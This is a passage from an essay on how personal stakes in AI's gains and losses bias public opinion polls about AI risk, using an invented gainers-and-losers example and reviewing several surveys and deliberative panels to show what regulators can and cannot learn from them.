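Everyone judges the hazard to be 6. Gainers expect a gain of 4, so they report 6 − 2 = 4. Losers expect a gain of −2, so they report 6 + 1 = 7. The share of gainers rises from 30% in the first year to 60% in the second, because AI has become useful to more people. The table shows two versions of that second year.

| Invented example | Gainers report | Losers report | Share of gainers | Average worry |
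| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1, hazard 6 | 4 | 7 | 30% | 6.1 |
| Year 2, hazard still 6 | 4 | 7 | 60% | 5.2 |
| Year 2, hazard up to 6.9 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 60% | 6.1 |

If the hazard stays at 6, average worry falls by 0.9, and a regulator might wrongly credit her new safety rules. If the hazard rises by 0.9, average worry doesn't change, and she would miss the rise.

A regulator could see the difference in each group's average, which stays the same when the hazard is unchanged and rises by 0.9 when the hazard rises. So the pollster needs to ask what each person expects to gain or lose, and to publish the results separately for gainers and losers. A regulator who wants a single number can weight the group averages by the groups' year 1 proportions. With the higher hazard, that gives 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.7 × 7.9 = 7.0, which is 0.9 above the year 1 average.

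The rule sets the strength of the effect at ½, which is probably too high for AI, since most studies have found that personal stakes have only modest effects on worry. The false fall in the example is this strength times the difference in expected gain times the change in the share of gainers, or ½ × 6 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the strength were 0.1, the fall would be only 0.18, which few polls could detect.

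Comparing gainers with gainers and losers with losers still leaves two problems. First, nobody knows how strongly stakes affect the reports. Gainers would report 4 and losers 7 if everyone judged the hazard to be 6 and stakes had a strength of ½. They would report the same numbers if stakes had no effect and gainers judged the hazard to be 4 while losers judged it to be 7, perhaps because gainers know the technology better. Sharing the gains would reduce worry only in the first case. Second, the strength could change over time. If it rose from ½ to ¾, gainers would report 3 and losers 7.5, even though the hazard hadn't changed.

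The other problem is that people change groups. Suppose that out of 70 losers, 30 judge the hazard to be 5 and 40 judge it to be 6.75, so their average is still 6. If the 30 who judge it to be 5 become gainers, the average report among the remaining losers rises from 7 to 7.75, even though nobody has changed their mind about the hazard. To avoid this, the pollster can interview the same people twice and compare only those who stayed in the same group.

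### Seven questions to put to a poll

Even a perfect correction for stakes would only recover the hazard as the public judges it, and most polls don't specify which hazard that is. A regulator can find out what a poll measures by asking:

- **Whose risk?** The clerk at the accounting firm could think the invoice system dangerous to himself, to the clients or to the whole country.
- **Which harm?** He could have in mind a leak, a wrong payment or a lost job.
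- **How likely is it?** People can be "concerned" about a harm whether they put its chance at one in two or one in a thousand.
- **How acceptable is it?** The owner and the clerk can expect the same number of leaks and disagree about whether to put up with them.
- **Who gains?** People may object to how the owner divides the savings.
- **What does the respondent expect to gain?** Without this, nobody can separate gainers from losers.
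- **Who was sampled?** Clients, staff and the general public could give very different answers.

The question "How many leaks of clients' records do you expect in the next ten years?" covers the first three, and "If there were two leaks, should the firm still use the system?" covers the fourth.

Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. The question behind this figure measures only the public's mood, not what people are concerned about. It measures mood well, and Pew varies the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" so that neither gains from always coming first. The figure was 50% in June 2025, and with about 3,500 people in the latest survey, the two-point rise could easily be chance.

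The longer trend also needs care because the question's wording changed. Roser notes that in 2021, when the figure was 37%, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Those examples are fairly harmless, so dropping them may explain part of the 15-point increase since then, but probably not most of it.

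The Ipsos survey may be the most informative of the five US surveys that Roser compared, because it recorded how strongly people felt. 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% called it "extremely good". But a regulator can't work out which rule to write from general opinions of AI, even strong ones.

### The same rating for different reasons

In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) criticise general risk ratings for not showing what people think the risk is. Someone who rates AI judges as "risky" might fear wrongful convictions, bias or a lack of empathy.

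In a June 2025 study, 488 Germans read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI system for legal advice. The two can't agree, so they go to court, where another AI system settles the dispute without a human judge. Participants described the risks and benefits of each use in their own words, then rated on a five-point scale whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

The average ratings for legal advice and settling the dispute were nearly identical, at 3.29 and 3.28, but the written answers showed a difference that the ratings alone did not. Mistakes by the AI were the most common worry in both cases. The second most common worry about legal advice was that the system might not know the applicable laws, while for settling disputes it was the lack of a human element. A developer could make the system more accurate and better informed, but that would not satisfy someone who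 wants a human to hear her case.

On average, participants leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits of AI legal advice were greater than the risks, even though they named 17 kinds of risk and only 8 kinds of benefit. The number of kinds doesn't show how large people think the risks are, because a person can see many small risks and one big benefit.

The study also suggests that measuring AI use is a poor substitute for asking people what they expect to gain. How often participants used generative AI did not significantly predict whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but believing that AI gives fair and trustworthy recommendations did. However, using AI may change that belief, and the estimated effect of use leaves out any such influence because the analysis held the belief constant.

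Researchers can confuse how large a risk is with whether it is acceptable, even when they ask about specific uses. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), workshop participants sorted police uses of AI into green (low risk, minimal checks), amber (medium risk, only in a specific context with rigorous checks) and red (unacceptable risk, do not deploy). Amber is useful to a regulator because it lets people accept a use conditionally. But no colour fits a use that is unlikely to hurt anyone and still unacceptable, or one that is dangerous but worth it. The researchers partly made up for this by inferring from the participants' written reasons which questions the participants had implicitly been asking.

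### Which decisions can a survey inform?

A regulator setting priorities can learn more from a survey that makes people choose between problems than from one that asks how much each problem worries them. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Similar shares were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) and that it would cost jobs (59%). But when they could pick only two priorities for Swiss AI policy, roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and only about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. A regulator who looked only at the first pair of figures would have thought the two problems equally urgent to the public. Some people may have left out unemployment because they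 see it as a matter for economic policy. Also, only about one in ten of the people invited took part.

Surveys can also show whether and how people want a government to share AI's gains. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 US adults could choose any of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. The poll doesn't show whether receiving a dividend would make people less worried about AI.

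Expecting gains from AI probably wouldn't remove the demand for regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that the share is still 43% among those who expect AI to have a very positive impact on the country, though they may not share in those gains themselves.

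A national poll is much less useful for deciding whether a town should accept a data centre. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports widespread opposition, but one town might welcome the tax revenue, and another might reject a project that most of the country likes. The developer or the council would need to survey the people who would live nearby, and tell them about the building's noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. They should ask about the project before they mention any payment, because in Wolfenschiessen the offer of money changed people's answers. Even then, a majority in favour doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose the risk on the households next door.

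For finding harms that experts have missed, open questions work best. EU law mostly leaves companies to assess the risks of their own AI systems, and Kieslich and colleagues argue that such assessments tend to concentrate on technical problems. Their participants raised others:

- One side could get misleading advice by describing the dispute in a one-sided way.
- People might file more lawsuits because AI makes the documents easy to write.
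- Courts might not take AI advice seriously, which would hurt anyone who relied on it.
- People who are good at using AI could gain an advantage over those who aren't.

Sampling matters less when a regulator uses a survey to find problems than when it uses one to estimate percentages. Roser left out polls that recruit from panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Kieslich and colleagues used a panel anyone can join and matched it to the German public only on age, gender and education, which is a reason to be cautious about their averages. But if even one participant notices a real problem, it is worth investigating, however the researchers recruited that person. Experts would then have to find out how common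 the problem is.

### Why a poll can't estimate the chance of catastrophe

The public has no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so it can't say how likely one is. The 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival were not estimating a probability.

Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem, because people's estimates are easy to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard University. The average rose by 6 percentage points. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and only 6 lowered it. People who already knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as everyone else before the event, but somewhat lower ones afterwards. The attendees may have learned something true, but the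 event didn't change the chance of a catastrophe, so a regulator can't use such averages to measure it.

Many people also have no estimate to give. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told the career advice group 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some AI questions when Pew offers that option. A poll in which everyone has to give a probability will include many guesses.

People can still say what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate, and for what benefit. This is a question of risk acceptance, on which experts have no special authority. A regulator could use their answers to decide how strong the evidence of safety must be before a company releases a system, and let specialists judge whether the evidence meets that standard.

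### When people hear the evidence first

A deliberative panel brings together a cross-section of the public to hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgement. Organisers usually invite a random sample of people, then draw lots among those who accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that such panels discuss issues well, can overcome polarisation and aren't easily manipulated by how elites present them.

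In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center brought together forty people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days to hear from experts and politicians and work in small groups. By the end, they reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change, but they also wanted many new rules. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI practices, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

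It isn't clear how far the change in the panel's views would extend to the Swiss public. The panel members had all volunteered for four days of discussion about AI. Very few were unemployed, and most of their households had enough money or a surplus, so the panel probably included few of the people with the most to lose. A university AI centre hosted the discussion, and its own professor gave the introductory talk. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they would have had trouble noticing if an argument had been left out. EPFL AI Center describes no control group, so some of the change could have come from spending four pleasant days with interesting people.

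The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a larger panel, also from November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. They discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but they became open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. This is more useful to a regulator than the percentage of people who are worried. However, the lab organised the panel with companies including Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in finding that people accept riskier uses under certain conditions. Outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

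Nobody seems to know yet whether personal stakes matter less after people have deliberated. The closest evidence concerns political parties. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed four US panels from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals, about half of them on AI chatbots. In the panels, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. It did not shrink in a separate group who discussed the same proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes. A regulator therefore probably can't get the benefits of a panel by having each citizen talk to a chatbot, though the panels also lasted much longer.

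Deliberation could affect party loyalty and personal stakes differently. Listening to the other side may weaken party loyalty. But a clerk who spends four days learning what AI can do may find that his job is in more danger than he thought. If Sears and Funk are right that personal stakes matter most when they are clear, his stake could then affect his judgement more than before.

In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban say earlier research found that deliberation can make people more optimistic about AI, but that it is unclear how much the effect varies between groups. They set out to compare people by age, gender, education and income in a panel covering Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Asking people what they expect to gain would be more direct than comparing them by these traits.

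In the invented example, gainers and losers start three points apart, at 4 and 7. If deliberation halved the effect of stakes, from ½ to ¼, they would report 5 and 6.5, and the gap would fall to 1.5. The gap would also shrink if the losers had merely learned that they would lose less than they feared, so the organisers would have to ask about expected gains again at the end. The EPFL AI Center had already asked its participants whether AI was likely to replace or transform their own job, but 40 people are too few for a reliable comparison.

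Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a design better suited to measuring how deliberation changes the gap between people who expect to gain from AI and people who expect to lose. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States discussed rules for algorithms that help make decisions about work, healthcare and housing, and the lab compared them with a control group of 273. If a similar study asked everyone in both groups what they expected to gain or lose, before and after the deliberation, a regulator could use the control group to estimate how much the gap would have changed without it.
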